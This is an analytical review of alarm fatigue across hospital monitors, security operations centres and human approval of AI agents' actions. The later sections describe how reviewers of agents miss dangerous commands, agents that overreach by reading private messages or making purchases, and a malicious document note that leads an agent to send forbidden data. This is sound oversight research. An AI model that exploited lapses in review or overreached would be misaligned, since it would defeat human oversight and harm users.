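*Improving the Quality of Nursing Care Through Clinical Alarm Management* (Ferreira, Carrajola and Catalão, 2026) reviews nine studies published between 2021 and 2025. The largest reduction was in a children's unit that widened its heart-rate and breathing-rate limits by about 15% and had up to 43% fewer non-actionable alarms. In another study, the total number of alarms rose after nurses began to customize limits. The review also reports fewer alarms after daily electrode changes but gives no figure. It cites a meta-analysis that found only a small overall effect of alarm-management programs on the number of alarms, with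 large differences between studies.

Waiting briefly before sounding an alarm can help because many alarms stop by themselves. In a Kenyan newborn unit, 87% of 565,413 alarms lasted 30 seconds or less, according to *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds*. In the San Francisco study, only 9% of 6,196 alarms for one sign of poor blood flow to the heart lasted more than a minute, the shortest duration that meets the clinical definition. A one-minute delay would have removed about 91% of these alarms. A delay wouldn't help in the same way with AI agents, because an uncertain action, such as a deletion, doesn't become safe while the system waits.

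Ruppel, De Vaux and colleagues (2018) tested software that suggests when to change an alarm limit, in *Testing physiologic monitor alarm customization software to reduce alarm rates*. If a nurse silenced the same alarm five times within 30 minutes, or the alarm condition had lasted more than 20% of that time, a message on the monitor offered to adjust the limit. In a 56-bed intensive care unit, the targeted alarms fell by 4.7%. Blood-pressure alarms fell by 15.9%, breathing-rate alarms by 11.8% and heart-rate alarms by 9.3%, while oxygen alarms hardly changed.

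In a survey after the change, fewer nurses reported having seen someone ignore an important alarm. This is the study's only hint that responses improved, and it doesn't come from measured response times. The researchers found no alarm-related harm to patients before or after the change, so the study could not show that safety improved. At least one author worked for Philips, which makes the software.

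Ferreira and colleagues found that researchers rarely assessed patient outcomes, and they warn against treating fewer alarms as evidence of greater safety. Ong, Vidanes and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Noise and Alarm Burden in Adult Intensive Care Units*, also consider the effects of alarm management on safety uncertain, and found no proof that programs combining several measures work better than single measures. They mention a review of seven studies in which alarm management software shortened nurses' response times, but give it limited weight because the interventions and measurements varied so much.

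### Deaths and the diagnosis of fatigue

The best-known evidence for alarm fatigue comes from patient deaths. In 2010, a patient at a prestigious American medical center went into cardiac arrest after several low heart rate alarms that nobody working on the unit that day remembered hearing. Drew and colleagues report that federal investigators called this "indicative of alarm fatigue" and concluded that the fatigue had contributed to the patient's death.

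That conclusion is plausible, but the investigators inferred fatigue from the staff's failure to remember the alarms. Staff could also have missed them because they were busy elsewhere or out of earshot. *The Impact of Frequent Alarm Exposure on Intensive Care Nurses* (Bråberg, Vesterlund and colleagues, 2026) describes two other deaths in which no alarm sounded. In one case, staff had turned off the alarms after an operation and not turned them back on. In the other, the monitoring equipment was off. Staff may switch alarms off because earlier ones annoyed them, or may just forget to turn them back on, and the two problems call for different remedies.

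Such cases show that patients can die when alarms go unanswered, but not how often fatigue is the cause, because investigators examine the alarms that preceded a death and not the many that staff ignored without harm.

Apart from accident reports, research on alarm fatigue relies mostly on what nurses say about it. The review by Bråberg and colleagues covers 13 studies and draws heavily on nurses' own accounts. In one of these studies, 93% of nurses said that alarm fatigue led to silencing or ignoring alarms. Such answers are good evidence that alarms exhaust nurses, but an exhausted nurse may still answer every important alarm. *Assessment of alarm fatigue among intensive care unit nurses* used a 27-item questionnaire with 70 German nurses and found no significant difference between those who worked more than eight days a month and those who worked fewer. With so few nurses, the study could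 easily have missed a moderate difference.

Researchers don't agree on how to define or measure alarm fatigue. Michels, Gilbert and colleagues (2025), in *Alarm fatigue in healthcare*, found no shared definition. *Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit* reports no consensus on how to measure alarm fatigue and no good evidence on how strongly it depends on the number of alarms. For computerized alerts, *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* includes a high override rate in its definition of alert fatigue, which would count doctors as fatigued even when they correctly override many useless alerts.

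HealthDay covered the second video study under the headline *Chronic Alarm Fatigue Key Determinant of Response Time* (2017). The headline's claim about fatigue is an inference, because the study measured response times and the circumstances around them, not fatigue. The one variable that counted recent needless alarms had no effect on response times.

### Too many alarms, or too few real ones?

Hospital data rarely separate the effect of the number of alarms from the effect of their precision. On the ward in the first video study, 99% of alarms were non-actionable, so counting those was almost the same as counting all alarms. Staff there could have responded more slowly because of noise and interruption just as well as because of distrust.

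Comparing the two units in that study suggests that precision affects response time. Nurses took a median of 3.3 minutes to respond in intensive care, where 13% of alarms were actionable, and 9.8 minutes on the ward, where 1% were. But intensive care nurses also had fewer and sicker patients, and either difference could explain the gap. The second study found that nurses responded faster to patients who had already had an alarm that needed intervention, but found no effect from the number of recent needless alarms. The faster responses are consistent with nurses tracking how often a patient's alarms are real, but nurses may also respond faster because an earlier emergency is a good reason to worry about a patient.

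Reducing alarms usually changes their number and their precision by very different amounts. Suppose a ward has 1,000 alarms, 10 of them actionable, and wider limits remove 43% of the non-actionable alarms and none of the actionable ones. The nurses now hear 574 alarms, but precision has risen only from 1% to 1.7%. They should respond noticeably better if the number of alarms was wearing them down, but about as before if the low precision was. Hospitals that change their limits could test this by timing responses before and after, but most have only counted the alarms.

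Anyone who tunes a detector for agent actions faces the same uncertainty. If a developer removed 43% of the false flags in the earlier example without losing any real ones, the reviewer would get about 60 flags a day instead of 103, but 95% of them would still be false.

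## Security operations centers

A security operations center is a team that watches an organization's computers and networks for attacks. Its analysts work much like people who review an AI agent's actions, in that they read a short record of something a computer did, look for context and decide whether the activity was harmful. The main difference is that a flagged agent action waits for a decision, while a security alert usually describes something that has already happened.

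Security analysts can also have a workload similar to that of the reviewer in the earlier example, who had 103 flags a day with a precision of 3%. Roden (2019), in *An Empirical Study of Factors Impacting Cyber Security Analyst Performance*, writes from experience as an analyst at the University of North Carolina Wilmington. The university's monitoring system raised about 100 alarms a day, and there were two to four real incidents. If every incident raised one alarm, precision was between 2% and 4%.

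### How an alert reaches an analyst

Firewalls, intrusion detectors and similar tools compare network activity with written rules and raise an alert when something matches. Most centers feed these alerts into a central system, together with logs and facts about the organization's machines. The system combines all this and raises alarms that an analyst has to check by hand (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, *99% False Positives*, 2022).

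A junior, or "tier-1", analyst is usually the first to see an alert. *‘Give Me Structure’* (Kersten, Mulders and colleagues, 2023) lists what such an analyst should look into, including whether the detection rule is specific or fires easily, whether the same alert has been false before, how the affected machine normally behaves, and whether the attack succeeded. The analyst then either dismisses the alert or escalates it to a more experienced colleague, whose time is wasted if the escalation was a mistake. If the analyst wrongly dismisses the alert, an attacker may be left undisturbed.

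Employers can push analysts toward either escalating or dismissing alarms. Analysts who monitor other companies' networks told Alahmadi and colleagues that they escalated too many alarms because they feared looking incompetent or incurring fines. Some centers judge analysts by how many cases they close, which rewards quick dismissals.

### False alarms and benign triggers

Alahmadi and colleagues surveyed 20 practitioners and interviewed 21 at seven centers. In the survey, 14 of the 20 agreed that their tools often produce false positives. Estimates of precision varied widely. One practitioner said that one in 100 alerts was a real threat, and another said 50 in 200. An interviewee put false positives at 99% of alarms and added, "we still have to look at them".

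But the interviewees didn't all mean the same thing by "false positive". Some distinguished a *false alarm*, where no security event took place, from a *benign trigger*, where the rule fired correctly but the organization accepts the event. For example, a rule that detects outdated versions of Java will keep firing at a company that knowingly runs them. Alahmadi and colleagues concluded that most of the 99% were benign triggers.

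A more accurate rule reduces false alarms but not benign triggers, because recognizing those requires knowledge of the organization. One team investigated a large flow of data from a customer to another company before learning that the customer had just bought that company.

Some cases are hard to classify. "Drop table" is a database command that deletes a table, and attackers try to insert it into websites. One customer sold a piece of furniture called a drop table, and every sale set off the alarm for this attack. The rule matched the words as intended, but nothing resembling an attack took place. The analysts couldn't switch the rule off because it also caught real attacks.

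Flags based on an agent's uncertainty can be wrong in the same two ways. If the flagged prediction turns out to be right, the flag is a false alarm. If the prediction was wrong but the action did no harm, the flag is like a benign trigger. Of the 500 uncertainty flags in the earlier example, 300 were false alarms, 190 were benign triggers and 10 concerned harmful actions. Better uncertainty scores would remove only the false alarms.

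An earlier interview study by Kokulu and colleagues (2019) found that practitioners didn't consider false positives a significant problem. They may not have counted benign triggers as false positives, though that is only a guess. Both studies relied on practitioners' accounts of their work, and neither measured how many real attacks the practitioners dismissed.

### What 14 million alerts contained

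In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024) worked with the nine-person security team of the National Center for Supercomputing Applications, a research facility in Illinois, and sorted the network alerts from December 2020 to July 2022 by cause.

| Cause | Alerts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attack | 1,114 | 0.01% |
| Attempted attack that failed | 3,948,645 | 27% |
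| Benign trigger | 7,057,012 | 49% |
| Unknown | 3,422,763 | 24% |

Precision was about 0.008% if only alerts for successful attacks count as true, and at least 27% if alerts for failed attempts also count. The 1,114 alerts for successful attacks came from three attacks, one of which produced 1,101 of them. The precision of hospital alarms similarly depended on whether every true alarm counted or only those that warranted treatment.

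The categories are approximate despite the exact counts. The researchers identified failed attempts mainly by whether the center's software had automatically blocked the sender. They counted benign triggers conservatively, so the true share is probably higher. However, about 2.7 million of the benign triggers they counted were messages about logging failures and similar events unrelated to attacks. The unknown alerts may include undiscovered attacks.

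Even the team's own activity could be hard to recognize. The most persistent apparent attacker, active on 573 days, was an undocumented scanner that a team member had set up to test the blocking system.

Automatic blocking dealt with 45% of the alerts, which left about 13,764 a day. If all nine team members had done nothing but read alerts for eight hours a day, they would have had less than 19 seconds for each one. Most alerts therefore can't have received nearly as much attention as a reviewer could give each of 103 flags.

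The alerts missed some attacks despite their volume. Of 11 successful attacks between 2018 and 2022, the team found seven through the network monitor and learned of the other four from users or other sources. In November 2021, an intruder got into a database server through an account with no password. No alert fired until 3:44 a.m., when the captured server began scanning other machines. The server set off more than a thousand alerts, but an analyst didn't recognize the attack until 7:11 a.m. The center had 17,839 alerts that day, which may explain the delay. The early hour may also explain it, since the team discovered most attacks during working hours, with a peak between 8 and 10 a.m.

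### An experiment with a fixed number of alarms

In hospitals, low precision and high alarm volume usually occur together, so it is hard to tell which affects staff. *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate on Analyst Performance* (Layman and Roden, 2023) kept the number of alarms constant and varied only the share that were false.

Participants, most of them students, played junior analysts. Each judged 50 alarms about "impossible travel", in which one user logs in from two distant cities within too short a time to travel between them. For each alarm, they saw the cities, the time between logins, the number of failed attempts and the likelihood that the user had disguised their location with a virtual private network, and chose whether to escalate. Nobody told them how many alarms were false or whether their answers were right. The analysis covered 51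 participants.

| | 50% false alarms | 86% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 25 | 26 |
| True alarms among the 50 | 25 | 7 |
| True alarms escalated (median) | 83% | 86% |
| Share of escalations that were right (median) | 0.80 | 0.33 |
| All decisions that were right (mean) | 75% | 76% |
| Time per alarm (mean) | 15.6 seconds | 21.4 seconds |

Layman and Roden call the fourth row the analyst's precision. It describes the alarms that a participant chose to escalate, not the alarms that the system raised. They suggest that it fell from 0.80 to 0.33 partly because participants who saw more true alarms learned to judge better. But Bayes' rule predicts about the same fall even if everyone judged equally well:

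odds that an escalated alarm is true = (true alarms / false alarms) × (share of true alarms escalated / share of false alarms escalated)

The second fraction measures how well a participant tells true alarms from false ones. In the group with 50% false alarms, the first fraction is 1. A precision of 0.80 means odds of 4 to 1, so the second fraction must be 4. With the same ability, participants who saw seven true alarms and 43 false ones would have odds of 7/43 × 4, or 0.65, equivalent to a precision of 0.39.

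This is a rough estimate, because medians don't combine exactly. The means give a second estimate. Participants in the 50% group escalated 78% of true alarms and were right 75% of the time overall, which implies that they escalated 28% of false alarms. Dividing 78% by 28% gives 2.8 for the second fraction, and the predicted precision is then 0.31. The 86% group's actual precision had a median of 0.33 and a mean of 0.42. The fall in precision is therefore not evidence that false alarms made anyone a worse judge, and the nearly equal shares of right decisions in the two groups support this conclusion.

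The extra time is firmer evidence of an effect on people, because the mix of alarms is unlikely to explain all of it. If each type of alarm took the same time in both groups, a false alarm would have to take about 24 seconds and a true one about 8 to produce the two averages, and that difference seems too large. Layman and Roden suggest that participants put more effort into checking because they distrusted the system, or had seen too few true alarms to know what one looked like.

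However, the two groups may not have been comparable. The article says that the researchers assigned participants at random, but Roden's thesis on the same experiment reports that an entire class of 20 students ended up in the 50% group by mistake. The 11 volunteers from outside the classes averaged 23.6 minutes on the task, compared with 16.7 for all participants, and most of them were in the other group. If all 11 were, the gap between the groups without them would be only about two minutes instead of 5.3. The class in the 50% group was also a course on information security, whose students may have worked faster anyway.

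The finding that both groups caught about the same number of true alarms is also weak. There were only seven true alarms, so each additional miss lowers a participant's catch rate by 14 percentage points. The thesis counted only two true alarms in the group with more false alarms, so the researchers evidently relabeled five borderline alarms as true before they published the article. This changed which group did better. Under the original labels, the group with more false alarms caught 98% of true alarms on average, compared with 84% for the other group. Under the new labels, the averages were 69% and 78%.

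Roden believes that a stream of false alarms can help analysts by teaching them what normal activity looks like, so that they notice anything unusual. This is plausible for someone who watches one network for months, but the thesis offers little support for it. One of its two true alarms was designed to be obvious, and the main task lasted less than 20 minutes on average, too short to show the effect of months of false alarms. Even the less precise system had a precision of 14%, well above the 1% attack rate at which Sawyer and Hancock saw people miss malicious emails.

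### How analysts come to dismiss real alerts

Kersten and colleagues tested ten newly hired tier-1 analysts at a commercial center in the Netherlands. Each analyst judged 80 alerts in batches of 20. The alerts came from a real customer's network, except for 22 that the researchers produced by replaying recorded attacks, so at least 11% of the alerts were worth escalating.

Five analysts worked as they normally would. The other five followed a four-stage, 13-step process that made them gather several kinds of evidence before deciding. The researchers scored the new analysts on the 50 alerts, out of 200, that a more senior analyst had labeled.

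| | Usual method | Structured process |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts worth escalating, judged correctly | 29 of 44 (66%) | 39 of 44 (89%) |
| Other alerts, judged correctly | 53 of 56 (95%) | 53 of 56 (95%) |
| All labeled alerts, judged correctly | 82% | 92% |

The 66% reviewer catch rate means that analysts using their usual method dismissed a third of the alerts they should have escalated. The lowest-scoring analyst caught three of eight, and the highest-scoring caught eight of nine.

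Their notes show how this happened. One analyst dismissed an alert about a machine communicating with criminals' servers because the exchange contained only 10 packets, below a cutoff of 50 that the center used for password-guessing attacks, which are unrelated to this kind of alert. Two others dismissed a true alert because alerts of its type had usually been false, an example of the cry-wolf effect. An analyst who followed the process also expected a false alarm and wrote that this type was "never interesting for us", but found a related alert and escalated anyway.

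The structured process seems to have raised the catch rate without adding false escalations, but the evidence is less clear than it looks in the table. On the 150 unlabeled alerts, analysts who followed the process escalated 25 times and the others 15 times, and nobody knows how many of those escalations were right. The groups also weren't random, because the first five hires used the process and received extra training in it, while the next five served as the comparison. The senior analyst who supplied the correct answers had helped to design the process.

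Kersten and colleagues allowed about 10 minutes per alert when planning their experiment, but they didn't measure how long the process took. At 10 minutes each, 103 flags a day would take a reviewer about 17 hours.

Analysts can also be right without knowing why. In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) gave 12 full-time analysts six cases based on real alarms from the analysts' own center. One was a scheduled security scan that looked like an attack. The analysts judged 83% of the cases correctly, but only 39% of their explanations identified the actual cause. Neither expertise nor confidence predicted who would explain a case correctly. The percentages are rough because the study used only six cases at one center, but they are a reason not to treat correct decisions as proof of understanding. An analyst who dismisses a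 harmless scan for the wrong reason may later use the same reasoning to dismiss a hostile scan.

### The Target breach

In late 2013, thieves stole about 40 million payment card records and 70 million other customer records from the American retailer Target. People often cite the case as an example of alarm fatigue, because Target's software had detected the intruders.

FireEye's detection software raised urgent alerts on November 30, 2013, as attackers installed a program to move stolen data out of Target's network, according to *A “Kill Chain” Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014), a Senate Commerce Committee staff report based on media accounts and expert analyses. More alerts followed on December 2, the day the data began to leave. Target officials testified that they learned of the breach only when the Justice Department contacted them on December 12.

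The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Target knew of data breach Nov. 30, but declined to act* quotes a Target spokeswoman as saying that the security team evaluated the activity and decided it "did not warrant immediate follow up". Alahmadi and colleagues write that Target's team in Minneapolis ignored the alert, which is a stronger claim than the spokeswoman's.

The reason for the decision is much less certain. The alert's generic name, "malware.binary", gave the team little information. Two outside experts guessed that Target probably received hundreds of such alerts a day. Associated Press' *Target acknowledges it didn't take immediate action on cyber breach alert* (2014) quotes the company on the "vast number" of technical events it logged each week, but most logged events aren't alerts. The Senate staff suggested only that the team might have taken the alert for a false positive if the system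 raised alarms often. None of these accounts gives the number of alerts the software raised or how many were real. Target is a documented case of people misjudging a true alert, but alarm fatigue is only one possible explanation.

### Letting software dismiss alerts

The FireEye software could have deleted the malicious program automatically, but Target had reportedly turned that feature off. The outside experts said that most customers did the same, because the software sometimes mistook legitimate files for malicious ones and interrupted email and web traffic. A false alarm takes an analyst a few minutes to review, but an automatic response to one can stop a business from working.

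AI triage usually only decides which alerts people see, or in what order. Only two of the 20 practitioners in Alahmadi and colleagues' survey used machine-learning tools, though that figure is probably out of date. *Ruling the Unruly* (2025) describes tools that classify, rank or group alerts, but repeats a criticism that they are "end of pipe" solutions, because they sort through the large number of alerts that vague rules produce, when more specific rules would have prevented many of them.

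Training such tools is difficult. Yang and colleagues point out that public datasets usually divide network traffic into attacks and harmless activity, with far more attacks than a real network has. Benign triggers and failed attempts don't fit either label. If developers label them as attacks, the tool may learn to raise more useless alerts, but if they label them as harmless, it may learn to ignore activity that looks just like an attack. Yang and colleagues found that the three successful attacks in their data produced unusually rare combinations of alerts, which a tool could look for, but three cases are too few to show how reliable this would be.

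A tool can also learn from analysts' past decisions, but it may copy their mistakes. In Kersten and colleagues' experiment, analysts who used their usual method dismissed a third of the alerts that mattered, and a tool trained on decisions like theirs would learn to do the same. Moosmann and colleagues' results suggest that asking analysts to record their reasons wouldn't solve the problem, because most of the reasons would be incomplete or wrong.

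Even a very good filter might not give analysts precise alerts. Suppose an AI system had dismissed 99% of the 13,764 daily alerts that remained after automatic blocking in Illinois, without losing any from the three known successful attacks. Analysts would have had about 138 alerts a day, a manageable number for a team of nine. But on 575 of the 578 days, none of those alerts would have come from a known successful attack. The remaining alerts would also be harder to judge than average, since people tend to get the cases that software can't classify with confidence.

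## What happens when people review AI agents' actions

In the largest experiment on people approving an AI agent's actions, reviewers stopped fewer than one dangerous command in seven. Smaller experiments with other tasks found catch rates from about 33% to 76%. None of these experiments was designed to test how the share of harmful actions affects the catch rate, so the effect of low precision has to be inferred from studies that differ in many other ways.

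### One dangerous command among routine prompts

Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so approving it did no damage.

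The testers rejected the command in 143 cases, a catch rate of 13.6%. The rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

This decline looks like habituation or a vigilance decrement, but the two figures come from different people because each tester saw only one dangerous command. Testers who click through prompts quickly are more likely to reach 50 of them, and they may have been less careful from the start. Anthropic doesn't report how many testers were in each group or how the vendor chose when to make the swap.

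Even the early figure of 17% is low, and fatigue during the session can't explain much of it. Testers may have brought habits from their own work with coding agents. They also had little to lose, because the vendor's test environment contained none of their own projects. But people who know they are being evaluated may take more care than usual.

It isn't clear how well the testers could understand the commands. Anthropic calls them professional testers in its announcement but "paid developers" in the caption of its chart. The announcement doesn't list the commands, so outsiders can't judge how obvious the danger was. Anthropic also had a reason to want a low figure, since it published the result to justify replacing the prompts with its automatic classifier, which blocked 89% of the same commands.

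For these reasons, the rate among people guarding their own files probably isn't exactly 13.6%. But it would have to be several times higher for manual approval to be a dependable safeguard.

Testers stopped only six of the 116 commands that the classifier let through, or 5%, so they added little to what the software caught. They stopped 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked. Commands that are hard for the software to recognize may also be hard for people.

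### What approval rates leave out

The 97% approval rate for Claude Code's permission prompts is weak evidence of inattention, because a careful reviewer would also approve nearly all of them. Users probably reject more prompts than there are harmful actions, presumably because they also reject harmless commands that don't help with the task.

Anthropic's better argument for inattention is that the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, so they evidently don't approve everything by reflex. But the two rejection rates could differ this much even if users read plans and commands equally carefully, because a plan contains many choices a user might want to change, while a command that carries out an approved plan seldom needs rejecting.

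Changes in the approval rate are just as hard to interpret. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, cite an earlier approval rate of 93% for Claude Code. An increase from 93% to 97% could mean that users are paying less attention, that the agent is proposing fewer bad actions, or that the mix of prompts has changed.

Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more, 107 of whom answered questions about permission requests. About 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skim them, and 21% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee said that close review defeats the purpose of a fast agent, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something".

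However, 77% said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 64% said they do so when a request is unexpected. If that's true, reviewers who approve most requests could still be using their attention sensibly, by glancing at routine commands and checking deletions carefully.

Anthropic's result suggests that selective reading doesn't work well in practice. Most testers approved a clearly dangerous command, which is what selective readers say they look for. Someone who clicks by habit may not notice that a prompt is about a deletion, and so may not read it carefully. Salerno and colleagues' respondents may also have overstated their care, or they may really be more careful than paid testers.

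*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers on how often they approve seven types of agent action without close review. Most (64%) said they often do so for at least one type. For individual types, the share ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected tools.

Among developers who carefully review an agent's code, 61% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 67% of other developers, a gap that could be due to chance. Reviewing the code carefully can't make up for approving actions carelessly, because a command that deletes a database may leave no trace in the finished code.

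Developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents were more likely to approve actions without close review. Of these developers, 70% said they often did so for at least one type of action, compared with 43% of those who hadn't heard of one. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, since heavy users could have both heard of more problems and approved more actions. Developers of safety-critical systems also reported more approval without close review for six of the seven types of action. A single survey can't show that awareness makes people careless, but these answers give little reason to think that warning reviewers about the dangers would be enough to make them review more closely.

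### When more than a third of the actions overreach

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, found a much higher catch rate than Anthropic did. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised an AI assistant through a simulated day of email and travel. Eleven of its 18 actions were necessary for the day's tasks. The other seven overreached (went beyond what the user had asked for), for example by reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

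In one group, 34 people decided on every action. They blocked 59.6% of the overreach and only about 6% of the necessary actions. How often they blocked overreach depended heavily on the action: 88% approved a call to the airport to confirm the flight, but only 21% approved a public post saying that the user was traveling. Many participants probably considered the call helpful, so approving it may not have been an oversight. Excluding the call, the group blocked 68% of the overreach.

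The gap between the catch rates of about 60% in Yan's study and 13.6% in Anthropic's fits a prevalence effect, because 39% of the actions in Yan's study overreached, while Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command per session. The signal detection formula from earlier suggests that the effect could be large enough to explain the gap. Yan's participants rejected 59.6% of overreaching actions and 6% of necessary ones, which corresponds to a *d′* of about 1.8. If the same people weighed the two kinds of error against each other as before, but only one action in 50 overreached, the optimal criterion would lower their catch rate to about 5%.

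Yan's other two groups don't support this explanation. In one, a model allowed eight actions by itself and sent participants the other 10, including all seven that overreached, so the precision was 70%. This is closer to flagging than to blanket prompts. In the other, participants first chose whether to allow, forbid or be asked about each of four types of action, such as spending money or deleting something. They chose "ask" 81% of the time.

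| | Person decides every action | Model screens first | Person sets rules first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Prompts per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Share of prompts that concerned overreach | 39% | 70% | 52% |
| Overreach rejected when prompted | 60% | 54% | 33% |
| Time per prompt | 8 seconds | 12 seconds | 9 seconds |

With model screening, participants got fewer, more precise prompts and had more time for each decision, but they rejected no more of the overreach. The third group's low rate is harder to interpret because participants who had forbidden a type of action never got prompts about it, so the prompts went to people already more open to such actions. Yan also added people to this group after random assignment had ended.

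Yan's comparison suggests that precision matters less once it is high, but it doesn't rule out a prevalence effect at 3%. All three groups saw a far higher share of bad actions than most reviewers will, and with 10 to 18 prompts each, they had little chance to learn how common overreach was.

The two experiments also differed in ways unrelated to prevalence. Yan's participants read plain descriptions of everyday actions, while Anthropic's testers read computer commands. Yan's participants answered at most 18 prompts, while some of Anthropic's testers had answered more than 50 before the dangerous one appeared. The danger was probably greater in Anthropic's experiment, which should have made rejection more likely there. Because of these differences, we can't tell from the gap how much prevalence contributed.

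Yan also asked participants beforehand which actions they would want the assistant to take. Participants in the group that set rules later got 56 prompts about overreaching actions they had said the assistant should never take, and they approved 24. Participants in all three groups reported feeling highly in control, even though the third group let through the most overreach, so a reviewer's sense of control does not reliably indicate how well the review works.

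### What the approval screen shows

Some approval prompts don't contain the information that a careful reviewer would need. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) studied 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files. In 31 of them, the prompt didn't make clear what the command would do. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code is in that file to run.

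In other cases the command is clear and the problem lies in what the agent did earlier. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, give the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. A malicious note in a document leads the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file, which it then asks permission to send to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name looks ordinary, so nothing in the request shows that the user has forbidden it.

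Hossain and colleagues tested four approval screens on 80 volunteers, 20 per screen. Each volunteer judged six harmful and six harmless requests, for 960 decisions in total. The first screen briefly described the action. The second added its exact details, such as the file and the recipient. The third added the user's original instructions and a log of the agent's earlier steps. The fourth contained the same facts as the third but connected them in a statement of what the action would do, such as sending the auditor a file built from raw invoices.

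| Screen | Harmful requests rejected | Harmless requests rejected | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 45% | 8% | 16 seconds |
| Exact details added | 57% | 10% | 23 seconds |
| Instructions and log added | 68% | 13% | 39 seconds |
| Same facts, with the consequence stated | 76% | 14% | 33 seconds |

Volunteers with the fourth screen rejected harmful requests 31 percentage points more often than volunteers with the first, but rejected harmless requests only 6 points more often. The better screens therefore mainly helped people tell harmful requests from harmless ones, and did not just make people more suspicious.

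Most of the improvement came from adding facts. The benefit of stating the consequence is less certain. After adjustment for differences among tasks and volunteers, the fourth screen reduced approvals of harmful requests by 7.9 points compared with the third, but the 95% interval ranged from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. When the harm depended on a chain of earlier steps, volunteers approved seven of 30 harmful requests with either screen.

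The volunteers with the short description caught only 45% of the harmful requests because they didn't have the evidence to recognize the rest. Higher precision would not have provided that evidence. Low prevalence can't explain the misses, since half of all requests were harmful.

If the results of this experiment held for the 515 weekly flags in the earlier example, a reviewer using the fourth screen would stop about 12 of the 16 harmful actions, compared with seven using the first. The reviewer would also wrongly reject about 71 harmless actions instead of 42, and spend about 57 minutes a day on decisions instead of 28. But the results probably wouldn't hold at a precision of 3%, because reviewers who see mostly harmless requests may stop reading the longer screen. Hossain and colleagues expect habituation to become the main risk when harmful requests are rare, and call for studies that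 vary the share of harmful requests.

A summary of consequences can also mislead reviewers if the software that writes it makes a mistake. This experiment used only correct summaries, so it didn't test whether reviewers would notice an error.

### Reviewing finished work after a visible failure

An agent's obvious mistake might make people check its later work more closely. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Looks Fine to Me* with 36 participants, who each completed six short Python tasks with an AI agent. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it had a defect that made the automatic checks fail, and in two it had a silent defect, which the checks did not catch.

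Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%. They fixed about the same share whether the silent defect came before or after the visible failure in a round of three tasks. But how soon it followed the visible failure seemed to matter. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came right after a visible failure, and one of 11 when a task with correct code came in between.

The second figure comes from only six people, and the tasks varied greatly in difficulty, with the share of participants who found the defect ranging from 8% to 75%. The contrast remained after Dissanayake and colleagues adjusted for difficulty, but they call it suggestive, which seems right. Even if the effect is real, it would seldom help someone reviewing flags with 3% precision. That reviewer sees a harmful action about once in every 32 flags, and any extra care would usually wear off before the next harmful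 action.

In 65 of the 71 cases where participants missed a defect, they had checked the code in some way beyond the automatic checks. In 23 cases, their checks were generic, such as rerunning the example that came with the task. For example, the agent's code in one billing task ignored refunds. Someone could find this defect by entering a charge and an equal refund, but not by rerunning an ordinary example. In five other cases, participants produced output that revealed the defect but didn't realize what it meant.

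Participants who missed defects were usually still confident that their code met the requirements. They rated their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5 on 79% of the tasks with missed defects. Four of the six tasks contained some kind of defect, so rarity can't explain these misses either.

Participants in this experiment reviewed finished code, so they could take several minutes and run tests. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't. A reviewer who approves a command in a few seconds is much less likely to find a problem that takes a test to detect.

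### Careless reviewers or better agents?

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed reviewers over a longer period, seven months of 2025. It studied reviews of pull requests, which are proposed code changes that someone checks before they become part of a project. The data covered 11,429 reviews by 400 people, each of whom had reviewed at least 10 pull requests by AI agents.

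The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each reviewer's record to 36.8% in the second. When the researchers divided reviews into tenths by the reviewer's experience, the rate rose from 27.9% in the first tenth to 42.4% in the last. Comments on specific lines of code fell by 22%, from 1.01 to 0.79 per review.

Yu and colleagues think habituation is the most likely explanation. But the agents may also have improved, in which case reviewers would be right to approve more of their code. The researchers offer several arguments against this possibility, but none is conclusive.

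Approvals rose with a reviewer's experience but hardly at all with the calendar date. Better agents should have raised approvals for new and experienced reviewers alike, so this is some evidence that the reviewers changed. However, experience and date increase together in each person's record, and the typical reviewer had only 17 reviews, so the two effects are very hard to separate. Experience can also raise approvals without making reviewers less careful. For example, a reviewer who also assigns work to the agent may learn which tasks it does well.

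The researchers also compared agents' code with human code in the same projects. Approvals of human pull requests fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June, while approvals of agents' pull requests rose, so reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general. We would also expect this pattern if agents had improved and people hadn't.

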